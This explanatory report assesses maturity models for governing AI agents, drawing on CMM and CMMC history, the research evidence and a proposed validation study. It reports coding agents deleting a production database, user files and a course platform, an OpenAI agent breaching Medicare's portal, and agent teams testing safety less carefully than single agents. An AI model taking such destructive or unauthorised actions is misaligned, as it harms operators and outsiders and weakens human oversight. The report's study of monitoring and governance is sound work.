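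Solozobov's model starts with a question that an outsider is entitled to ask about one decision, such as "who authorised this refund, and under which policy?" It then checks whether the records establish each relevant fact. These facts include who acted and on whose authority, which policy applied, what limits were in force, what information the agent had, what it did and what resulted. The model has five levels:

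| Level | What the organisation can do |
|---|---|
| 1. Ad hoc | Staff piece the evidence together by hand when somebody challenges a decision, which takes days or weeks. |
| 2. Process-attested | The organisation has committees and control documents, but staff still reconstruct decisions by hand, in hours or days. |
| 3. Property-instrumented | Software records the relevant facts by design, so reconstruction takes minutes or hours. |
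| 4. Sufficiency-tested | The organisation has tried its records against a set of questions and knows which they can answer. |
| 5. Continuously attested | It monitors this all the time and gets an alarm when the records fall short, including after a change of model. |

An organisation's overall level is the lowest grade among the facts needed to answer the questions. The retailer might have excellent records of which agent paid each refund but none of which version of the refund policy was in force that day. If auditors ask about policy, the missing policy records determine the retailer's level. Policies and committees alone get an organisation no further than Level 2, so this model is much harder to satisfy with paperwork than most.

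Solozobov applied the method to public accounts of three incidents in which coding agents did serious damage. In July 2025 an agent on Replit's platform deleted a production database. In August a user of the coding tool Cursor reported that its agent had issued a command to delete the user's files. In February 2026 a session with Anthropic's Claude Code wiped an online course platform, including two and a half years of students' work, which the operator restored from backups. The public accounts of all three incidents show which agent acted and what it did, but they don't contain enough to reconstruct the policy or permissions that allowed it.

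These cases illustrate the question well but are little help in judging how good the companies' records were, because the companies may hold evidence they never published. Each incident scored 57.1% for completeness, averaged over seven facts. That score is generous because it counts the agent's unrecoverable reasoning as fully recorded, on the grounds that auditors should look at the agent's permissions instead. Without that item, the score would be 50%. Solozobov's other evidence comes from 140 invented scenarios, and he presents the whole exercise as a demonstration that the method can run, not as validation.

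### How CMMC dropped its maturity processes

The US Department of Defense has had to decide how much weight to give policies and plans as evidence. Its Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) grades contractors that handle sensitive but unclassified information. The department announced the scheme in 2019 to move away from "self-attestation", in which contractors vouched for their own security, according to its *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2023).

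The first version of CMMC had five levels and graded both practices and maturity processes. Practices were security measures, such as controlling who can log in. Maturity processes were signs that the organisation would keep up those practices, much like the "common features" of the original CMM. According to *CMMC Appendices V1.02* (2020), Level 2 required a policy for each area of security, and Level 3 required a plan with the resources to carry it out.

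After about 750 public comments and an internal review, the department announced CMMC 2.0 in November 2021. It cut the five levels to three. Industrial Cyber's *DoD's new CMMC program builds on previous framework* reports that CMMC 2.0 also removed the maturity processes from every level. The new Level 2 consists of 110 security requirements that the standards agency NIST had already published. The programme still has "maturity" in its name, but it now mostly grades whether contractors have specific safeguards.

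The department's stated goals for the revision included enforcing security standards and "minimizing barriers to compliance", and FedScoop's *CMMC 2.0 to pare down cybersecurity requirements for contractors* mentions critics who feared that small businesses could not afford the original scheme. These goals don't suggest that the department considers policies and plans worthless. It also still requires a written security plan that explains how the contractor meets each requirement.

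In one respect, CMMC 2.0 relies more on contractors' word than its predecessor did. Morrison Foerster's *Department of Defense Pivots on CMMC* notes that all five original levels required certification by an outside body, while the new version relies on self-assessment for Level 1 and, for some contracts, Level 2. In exchange, a senior official of the contractor must affirm every year that it still complies. This document is itself part of the control, because it gives the government someone to hold to account. The rules entered defence contracts on 10 November 2025, and McGuireWoods' *Department of Defense Issues Final Rule on Cybersecurity Standards for Contractors* (2025) warns that contractors who fall short risk allegations under the False Claims Act, which penalises false claims for government money.

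Prosecutors had already used that law against contractors over self-assessed scores. A contractor starts with 110 points and loses one, three or five for most requirements it has not met, so a score can fall as low as −203. MORSECORP, a defence contractor in Massachusetts, reported a score of 104 in January 2021. In July 2022 an outside consultant told the company its true score was −142. MORSECORP did not correct the score until June 2023, three months after receiving a subpoena. In March 2025 the Department of Justice announced that the company would pay $4.6 million to settle the case.

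The Georgia Institute of Technology's affiliated research corporation paid $875,000 in September 2025 to settle another case. The government alleged that the institute had reported a score of 98 for a "fictitious" environment rather than for a system that would hold defence information. The settlement did not establish liability.

Prosecutors choose strong cases, so these two can't show how often contractors inflate their scores. But MORSECORP's score was wrong by 246 points and stood for more than two years, even though the criteria were specific and a false score carried legal risk. The maturity models for agents that rely on self-assessment have vaguer criteria and usually no penalty for a false score, so a retailer that grades itself at Level 3 on one of them has less reason to be careful than MORSECORP had.

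### Written rules that change what agents do

Documents have so far looked like the weakest form of evidence, but for AI agents they have some experimental support. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) examines why a team of agents can act less safely than a single agent built on the same model, and tests several remedies, including a written safety specification.

In the main experiment, a manager agent and eight programmer agents built software to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. The data made it impossible to do both, so the agents had to choose how far to favour patients over savings. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Claude models tested, the share of cases caught was 59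 percentage points lower for teams than for a single agent. With two weaker models, the gap was five points or less.

Much of the difference came from diffusion of responsibility. Each programmer looked after its own part, and teams were less likely to test the finished software on real data or to fix the harm they found. The researchers then had the manager write a safety specification before dividing up the work and give it to every programmer. Across the five models, this raised the share of cases caught by about 15 percentage points. Making one programmer the safety lead raised it by about 26, and doing both raised it by about 32.

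The specification seems to have made each programmer more cautious in its own part, but it did not make teams test the finished software more often. Its effect also varied between models, so it was less dependable than the average suggests. On a second task, a news recommender, neither the specification nor the safety lead worked consistently alone. Combining them was the most reliable remedy on both tasks. The safer software catches more sepsis cases, but it also means treating more patients and spending more.

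The safety lead also came from a written instruction, in which the researchers told the manager to give one programmer responsibility for the safety of the whole system and permission to change any file. This was very close to a delegation of authority, and it addressed the diffusion of responsibility, which the specification did not. An assessor who dismissed all documents as paperwork would have missed the specification and the safety lead, the two things that helped these teams most.

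The result does not transfer directly to a company's policies for its staff, because the programmer agents received the specification with their tasks, whereas an employee may never open the handbook. The result also comes only from Claude models on a few tasks. But it suggests a simple test for any written rule that a company gives its agents. The retailer could run 1,000 past claims through its refund agent twice, with payments switched off, once with the refund policy in the agent's instructions and once without it. If the decisions differ no more than they would between two identical runs, the policy isn't controlling the agent, and the assessor should give it no more credit than any other description.

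## Whether a higher level goes with better results

Even if an assessor tests the retailer's controls thoroughly and awards it Level 3, the board doesn't know whether companies at Level 3 lose less to faulty agents, or notice faults sooner, than companies at Level 2. Researchers have compared software companies' maturity with their results since the early 1990s, and most have found some benefit. For agents, the evidence so far comes mainly from simulations and surveys.

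### What early users of the CMM reported

In 1993 the Software Engineering Institute asked people who ran process improvement programmes what they needed most, and their top answer was figures on the benefits. The institute approached 20 organisations that had adopted its methods early. *Benefits of CMM-Based Software Process Improvement* (Herbsleb, Carleton and colleagues, 1994) covers the 13 that took part, including Motorola, Hewlett Packard and an Air Force logistics centre. The organisations counted defects and lines of code differently, so the researchers compared each one only with its own earlier figures.

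| Result | Organisations | Range | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly gain in productivity | 4 | 9% to 67% | 35% |
| Yearly gain in defects found before testing | 3 | 6% to 25% | 22% |
| Yearly reduction in development time | 2 | 15% to 23% | 19% |
| Yearly reduction in defects reported after release | 5 | 10% to 94% | 39% |
| Value returned per dollar spent | 5 | $4.00 to $8.80 | $5.00 |

The reported gains include a return of five dollars for every dollar spent, but each row is based on only two to five organisations. The largest gain in productivity came mainly from comparing two projects. The second largest, 58% a year, included code reused from earlier work, and without that code it was 28%. One of the organisations with the steepest falls in defects had started with an unusually high number of them, so it had more room to improve.

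Herbsleb and colleagues acknowledged that all 13 organisations in their sample had had good experiences and were changing other things at the same time, such as their staff. Some might also have improved one result at the expense of another that they did not report. The researchers therefore presented the figures as a sign of what is possible in a favourable environment. Seven of the original 20 organisations had dropped out, some because they could not release their data and some because their measurements had little connection with the CMM. An organisation whose programme had collapsed would probably have had even less data to send.

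The study also measured the results of trying to improve, which is different from comparing levels. Bull HN, a computer company, began inspecting its designs and code at its Phoenix site in April 1990. Assessors placed the site at Level 1, the lowest level, that September. The site later estimated that code inspections saved $2.3 million, and that inspecting requirements and designs saved at least $1.2 million a year. Inspections are a form of peer review, which belongs to Level 3, so the site adopted one of its most valuable practices while it was still at Level 1. Its savings are therefore good evidence that inspections help, but weak evidence that reaching a higher level does.

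A later survey, *After the Appraisal* (1995), covered many more appraised organisations. Its respondents linked higher maturity with better products and more reliable schedules, and most called their appraisals accurate and useful. But the respondents reported both their maturity and their results themselves, and people who have spent years on an improvement programme have reasons to think well of it.

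### Comparisons between levels

Clark (2000), in *Quantifying the effects of process improvement on effort*, separated the effect of maturity from other influences on effort in a sample of 161 projects and found that rising one level reduced effort by 4% to 11%. This is far less than the early reports suggested. Paulk and colleagues expected most steps between levels to take about two years, and an organisation that gained 35% in productivity each year for two years would need 45% less effort for the same work (1 − 1/1.35² ≈ 0.45). The two studies measured different things, but one would expect such a gap if the early sample consisted of successes and some of the gains attributed to maturity came from other sources.

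Harter, Krishnan and Slaughter (2000), in *Effects of Process Maturity on Quality, Cycle Time, and Effort*, studied 30 software products from one large IT company and found that higher maturity went with better quality and, on balance, faster development with less effort. Higher maturity also added work, but the better quality saved more time and effort than that work took, apparently because developers had fewer defects to fix.

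*Software Effort, Quality, and Cycle Time* (Agrawal and Chari, 2007) reports in its literature review that a 1% improvement in maturity at this company went with a 1.589% increase in quality. That figure is hard to apply elsewhere because maturity levels are ranked, but the distances between them aren't measured. If maturity meant the level number, going from Level 2 to Level 3 would be a 50% improvement and would multiply quality by about 1.9 (1.5^1.589), but there is no reason to treat Level 3 as 50% more mature than Level 2.

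The severity of defects may matter more than their number. Harter, Kemerer and Slaughter, in *Does Software Process Improvement Reduce the Severity of Defects?*, followed one company for 20 years as it built a large inventory system and rose from Level 1 to Level 5. They analysed 7,545 defects and found that a defect was less likely to be severe at higher maturity levels. They also cite a less reassuring result from Hewlett Packard, where nine years of improvement cut defect density by a factor of 6 but the density of critical and serious defects by only a factor of 2.5.

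Following one company removes many of the differences that confuse comparisons between companies, but not the effect of time. The staff presumably learned a good deal about inventory software in those 20 years, as the level rose. The benefit was larger for big or complex projects and smaller where the requirements were ambiguous. That last result is discouraging for the retailer, because companies often use agents for work whose requirements nobody can fully write down, such as treating loyal customers fairly.

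### Thirty-seven projects at the top level

Agrawal and Chari's own study looked only at Level 5. They collected data on 37 projects from four large outsourcing companies. They tested which of about ten factors, including staff ability, schedule pressure and changing requirements, predicted effort, development time and defects. Only the size of the software had a significant effect. A project with 1% more code took about 0.61% more effort and 0.27% more time, and had 0.30% more defects. Agrawal and Chari concluded that a highly mature process greatly reduces the variation that the other factors cause.

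The sample contains no projects from lower levels, so it cannot show that maturity caused this. The other factors also had little chance to affect the results, because the projects ran under fairly easy conditions. Clients made an average of only seven changes to their requirements after agreeing them, and managers accepted the team's proposed schedule in 21 of the 37 projects. The companies also chose which projects to submit, and 37 projects are too few to detect moderate effects reliably.

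Agrawal and Chari report that their equations predicted effort and development time to within about 12%, against errors of 100% or more for some widely used methods. This is hard to reconcile with their other figures, because the projects varied enormously in size and size left about a third of the variation in effort unexplained. Errors by a factor of two should have been common. They may have calculated the errors on logarithms, the form in which they fitted the equations. If a project took 1,350 person-days and the equation predicted 2,700, the ordinary error would be 100%, but the error on the logarithms would be under 10%. The comparison with older methods would then be misleading. Even by the paper's own figures, predictions of defects were off by about 49%, and defects are the result closest to what the retailer wants to predict about its agents.

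*The Impact of Business Process Orientation on Financial and Non-Financial Performance* (Škrinjar, Bosilj-Vukšić and Indihar-Štemberger, 2008) is one of the fuller tests for business processes, based on a survey of companies with more than 50 employees in Slovenia and Croatia. Process orientation is how far a company organises itself around its processes instead of its departments, which is close to what the business process models grade. More process-oriented companies had better non-financial results and, through these, better financial results. A survey at one point in time cannot show which came first. A profitable company can afford process owners and improvement teams, so its success may have produced its maturity.

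### Bach's charge and the defenders' answer

James Bach, a process specialist at the software company Borland, argued in *The Immaturity of CMM* (1994) that the CMM attributes to processes what able people achieve. He wrote that good software comes from people who take the initiative to solve ambiguous problems, and that the model barely mentions them. Microsoft, Apple and Borland would probably all have been at Level 1, while IBM scored high but had, in his view, made a mess of a large air traffic control project. He thought the CMM's success stories could equally be evidence for "the success of people working together to achieve anything", since nobody had compared the model with an alternative.

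Bill Curtis, one of the CMM's authors, replied that the model was meant to help talented people coordinate their work, not to replace them. He also argued, in *A Mature View of the CMM*, that organisations can't rely on heroes because there are too few of them. He pointed out that most PC software companies from the early 1980s had since disappeared, so by citing the successful ones Bach was judging Level 1 by its survivors. This is a good point, but it applies equally to the 13 satisfied organisations in the institute's study.

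Curtis's answer about IBM is less convincing. He wrote that the air traffic project went wrong because IBM had bypassed many of its standard processes to meet an unrealistic schedule. That may be true, but if defenders credit successes to the process and blame failures on people who did not follow it, no result can be evidence against the model. He similarly attributed many failed improvement programmes to poor execution. If a high-scoring organisation could abandon its process on such an important project, its score was of limited use to the customer.

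Later studies partly support both men. Agrawal and Chari's review describes one study in which process maturity and staff ability both predicted the number of defects, though only weakly. In another, staff quality predicted product quality, while process improvement had no significant relationship with cost. Bach claimed in his introduction to a 2019 republication of his essay that "not a shred of actual evidence" had supported the CMM, which goes too far given Clark's results. He had been more moderate in a 1999 postscript, where he called the CMM useful as a list of issues to consider but objected to it as a philosophy of engineering. That view fits the evidence better, because the studies support many of the practices more clearly than they support the sequence of levels.

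Bach also warned of "level envy", in which a company pursues the next level instead of better work. Curtis, who had heard executives promise "Level 5 by 1995!", largely agreed. He wrote that when everyone has an interest in reaching the next level, an assessment becomes an audit with canned answers. If this is common, levels will predict results less well once companies start competing for them, so an early study of volunteers could overstate how well a model will work in ordinary use.

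When an organisation uses agents, good results may come from the AI model rather than from governance. Suppose the retailer reaches Level 3 in the same year that it switches to a better model, and its error rate falls from 2% to 1%. The new model might have halved the errors without any change in governance, though the governance team will be tempted to take credit. The retailer could separate the two effects by running past claims through both models under both the old and the new controls.

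*When Agent Governance Helps* (2026) reports experiments of roughly this kind on healthcare administration. Under a governance system called GAMPO, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi 2.7-code both completed more prior authorisation tasks, which involve deciding in advance whether an insurer will cover a treatment. Their success rate on the first attempt rose from 12% to 32%. In utilisation management, which reviews whether care is necessary, Gemini's score fell by about 0.25. The paper concludes that comprehensive governance helps when a model has capacity to spare for the task and gets in the way when it does not. The scores measure completed work rather than avoided harm, but the tests could show governance making results worse, as they did in utilisation management.

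### What 750 simulated runs can show

Acharya tested his five-level maturity model in 750 simulations covering five business scenarios and all five levels. Simulated organisations at Levels 4 and 5 had 96.4% fewer risk incidents than those at Level 1. They also scored 94.3% lower on an index of agent sprawl, and their effective task completion rate was 32.6% higher. Acharya presents these results as validation of the model.

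In a simulation, the researcher assigns each company its level, and that level can affect incidents only through rules the researcher has programmed. Suppose the researcher sets a Level 1 company to catch 5% of dangerous actions and a top-level company to catch 96.6%. Of every 100 dangerous actions, 95 would become incidents at Level 1 and 3.4 at the top level, a fall of 96.4%. These detection rates are invented, but they show how easily a choice of inputs can produce a figure like Acharya's.

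If every rule in a simulation makes higher levels better at preventing or catching faults, the top levels will have fewer incidents on average, and only the size of the difference is uncertain. They could have more incidents only if the simulation also allowed governance to do harm. For example, approvals might pile up until reviewers passed everything, or slow approvals might lead staff to build unregistered agents. A simulation that included such effects could be useful because it could show how many approvals a day would make the process do more harm than good.

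Acharya's statistics do not help with this problem. The differences between levels were significant at p < 0.001, but a researcher can make almost any simulated difference significant by running the simulation more times. The effect sizes were above 2.0, so the averages for different levels were more than two standard deviations apart. With a gap of exactly two, a randomly chosen run from the better level would beat one from the worse level about 92% of the time. Real companies rarely differ so clearly, and the wide gap may mean only that the simulation included little of the luck and disorder that affect them.

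*The CASE Framework* already cites Acharya's results as simulation evidence linking higher maturity to fewer incidents. But a board that sees the 96.4% figure in a sales presentation may not be told that it comes from a simulation.

### What surveys of maturity measure

*Context Engineering* (Vishnyakova, 2026) cites a 2026 Deloitte survey of 3,235 senior people in 24 countries, which found that only 21% of companies had a mature model for governing autonomous agents. If the respondents were a random sample, the margin of error would be about plus or minus 1.4 percentage points. That margin accounts for sampling error but not for respondents who misjudge their own companies.

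A modest number of misjudgements could account for much of the 21%. An executive may know that a governance committee exists without knowing whether anybody has tested the off switch. Suppose only 10% of companies have mature governance and 90% of those say so, while 13% of the others also claim it. The survey would report about 21% (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.13 ≈ 0.21), and more than half of the companies claiming maturity would be wrong.

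The figure measures how confident senior people feel, and if Deloitte repeats the question, it can show whether that confidence is growing. It may also be a rough upper limit on the true figure, since companies seldom understate their governance to a consultancy. It cannot show whether the confident companies have fewer incidents.

A trend could mislead too, because the companies that run agents change from one survey to the next. Vishnyakova also cites KPMG's quarterly survey of 130 American executives, in which the share of companies deploying agents fell from 42% to 26% in the last quarter of 2025. If the companies that withdrew were the least prepared, the average maturity of those still running agents would have risen even if no company had improved.

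### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government learned of it only in September, as Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

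Those dates cover at least three intervals: how long OpenAI took to notice what the agent had done, to understand whose system it had entered, and to tell the government. A three-month delay could result from poor monitoring, but a company with excellent monitoring could also take that long to notify the government while its lawyers discussed what to say. These problems have different remedies, so a maturity model would have to grade detection and notification separately.

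Most of the models for agents cover detection in some form. The upper levels of OWASP's and Microsoft's models, for example, require active monitoring. Prakash and colleagues' seven thresholds do not cover how long an incident goes unnoticed, so a hospital could meet them all and still take three months to find a breach. Solozobov's model would help after an incident is found, because good records of an agent's actions make it easier to work out which systems the agent reached.

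Coverage of notification is weaker. The CMM's quality assurance goals require that affected groups be told about problems, but this refers to groups involved in the project. ISO/IEC 42001 comes closer, with a control that calls for a plan to communicate incidents to users of the AI system, but the Australian government was not a user of the agent that entered its portal. A company with a good plan for informing its customers could still have no plan for informing an outside organisation whose system its agent had broken into. The retailer could face the same problem if its refund agent found a way into a delivery company's database.

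A useful assessment item would cover who must inform an affected outsider, how soon, and who can overrule a decision to wait. An assessor could test this in a drill by giving staff a realistic log of an agent entering someone else's system and timing how long they take to identify the owner and draft a notice that a senior manager is willing to send.

There seems to be no public maturity rating of how OpenAI governed its own agents before June 2026, so nobody can check whether a maturity model would have given warning. The ratings in *The CASE Framework* and *AgentStripes* cover individual deployments and public code, not whole companies. The announcements of the CMMI Institute's pilot gave no levels.

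Even a published rating would have been only a modest guide to whether a single breach would occur. Suppose companies at Level 4 have a breach once in ten years on average, and companies at Level 2 once in two years. The chance of at least one breach in a given year is then about 10% at Level 4 and 39% at Level 2. A breach at a Level 4 company should make a board more doubtful of the rating, but it would not refute the maturity model.

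### A study that could settle the question

*AgentStripes* proposes a validation study with a protocol to be registered in advance, which would stop the researchers from adjusting the test after seeing the results. Their choice of what to compare the levels with will matter as much. The paper's review of earlier work describes CLEAR, a framework that scores agents on cost, speed, reliability and other qualities. CLEAR's scores correlated at 0.83 with the judgements of 15 people who manage deployments, compared with 0.41 for accuracy alone. This shows that CLEAR captures what experts mean by "ready", but the experts could share blind spots.

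In a better study of companies, independent assessors would rate each company before knowing about its later incidents. Two teams would rate at least some of the companies separately, each collecting its own evidence. The researchers would keep the ratings secret for a year so that companies could not advertise them and the ratings could not influence how staff explained incidents. An insurer could require all its clients to take part, or a large buyer could require all its suppliers to, which would bring in companies that would never volunteer.

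Over that year the researchers would count incidents, using the same definition for every company. Simple counts would favour companies that detect a smaller share of their incidents. Suppose a poorly governed company has 100 incidents and detects 20% of them, while a well-governed company has 50 and detects 90%. The first would report 20 and the second 45, so the well-governed company would appear to have more than twice as many incidents, although it had half as many.

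The researchers can correct for this by planting harmless violations, such as an agent requesting a record it should not see, and counting how many each company notices. Dividing each company's reported incidents by the share of planted violations it noticed gives the true figures in this example (20 ÷ 0.2 = 100 and 45 ÷ 0.9 = 50). In practice the correction would be rougher, because real violations may be harder to spot than planted ones. Complaints from customers and outsiders would provide a further check.

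The researchers would also record when each incident began, when the company detected it, when it stopped the agent and when it told the people affected. They would have to include incidents that outsiders found first, since leaving them out would make slow companies look faster than they are. An unannounced drill would measure how long staff took to halt an agent, with the time ending at the agent's last action rather than when somebody pressed the stop button.

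A company with 500 agents will usually have more incidents than one with five, so the comparison has to allow for how much the agents do and how much harm they could cause. A standard way to do this is to model the expected number of incidents as

expected incidents = actions × exp(a + b × level + c × permissions)

Here "actions" is the number of consequential actions the agents take in the year, and "permissions" is a score for what they are allowed to do. If b is negative, higher levels go with fewer incidents per action. A b of −0.36 would mean about 30% fewer for each additional level. Because the steps between levels may be unequal, the researchers should also estimate each level's effect separately.

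Adjusting for permissions means comparing only companies whose agents have similar permissions. This would hide the benefit of giving agents fewer permissions, which is one of the best things a well-governed company can do. The researchers should therefore run a second analysis that adjusts for the agents' job, such as paying refunds, but not for the limits the company chose. If companies at higher levels had fewer incidents only in the second analysis, this would suggest that governance works mainly by restricting agents.

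The study would need roughly 90 companies at each of two levels to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between an average of five serious incidents a year at the lower level and 3.5 at the higher level. This assumes that companies at the same level also differ among themselves, with a standard deviation of about 70% of the average. Catastrophic incidents would be too rare to compare even with 180 companies, so the study would have to rely on the drills for those.

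The researchers should also check whether the level predicts incidents better than simpler measures, such as the company's size, its incidents in the previous year, or the result of a single shutdown drill. If the drill predicted incidents as well as the full appraisal, most boards should choose the drill. The researchers could also compare the staged level with the separate ratings from which the assessors derived it, to see whether combining them into one number loses useful information.

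A study of this kind could show that a level predicts results, but not that raising a company's level would improve them, because rich or careful companies might both score higher and have fewer incidents. The researchers would need an experiment to show that. Curtis wrote that the Software Engineering Institute had wanted to run one on the CMM but found few volunteers for the control group, since no shareholder would want "placebo improvements". The researchers could avoid this shortage by offering every company help to reach the next level and drawing lots to decide which companies receive it this year and which next year. Those that wait would be the control group for the first year.
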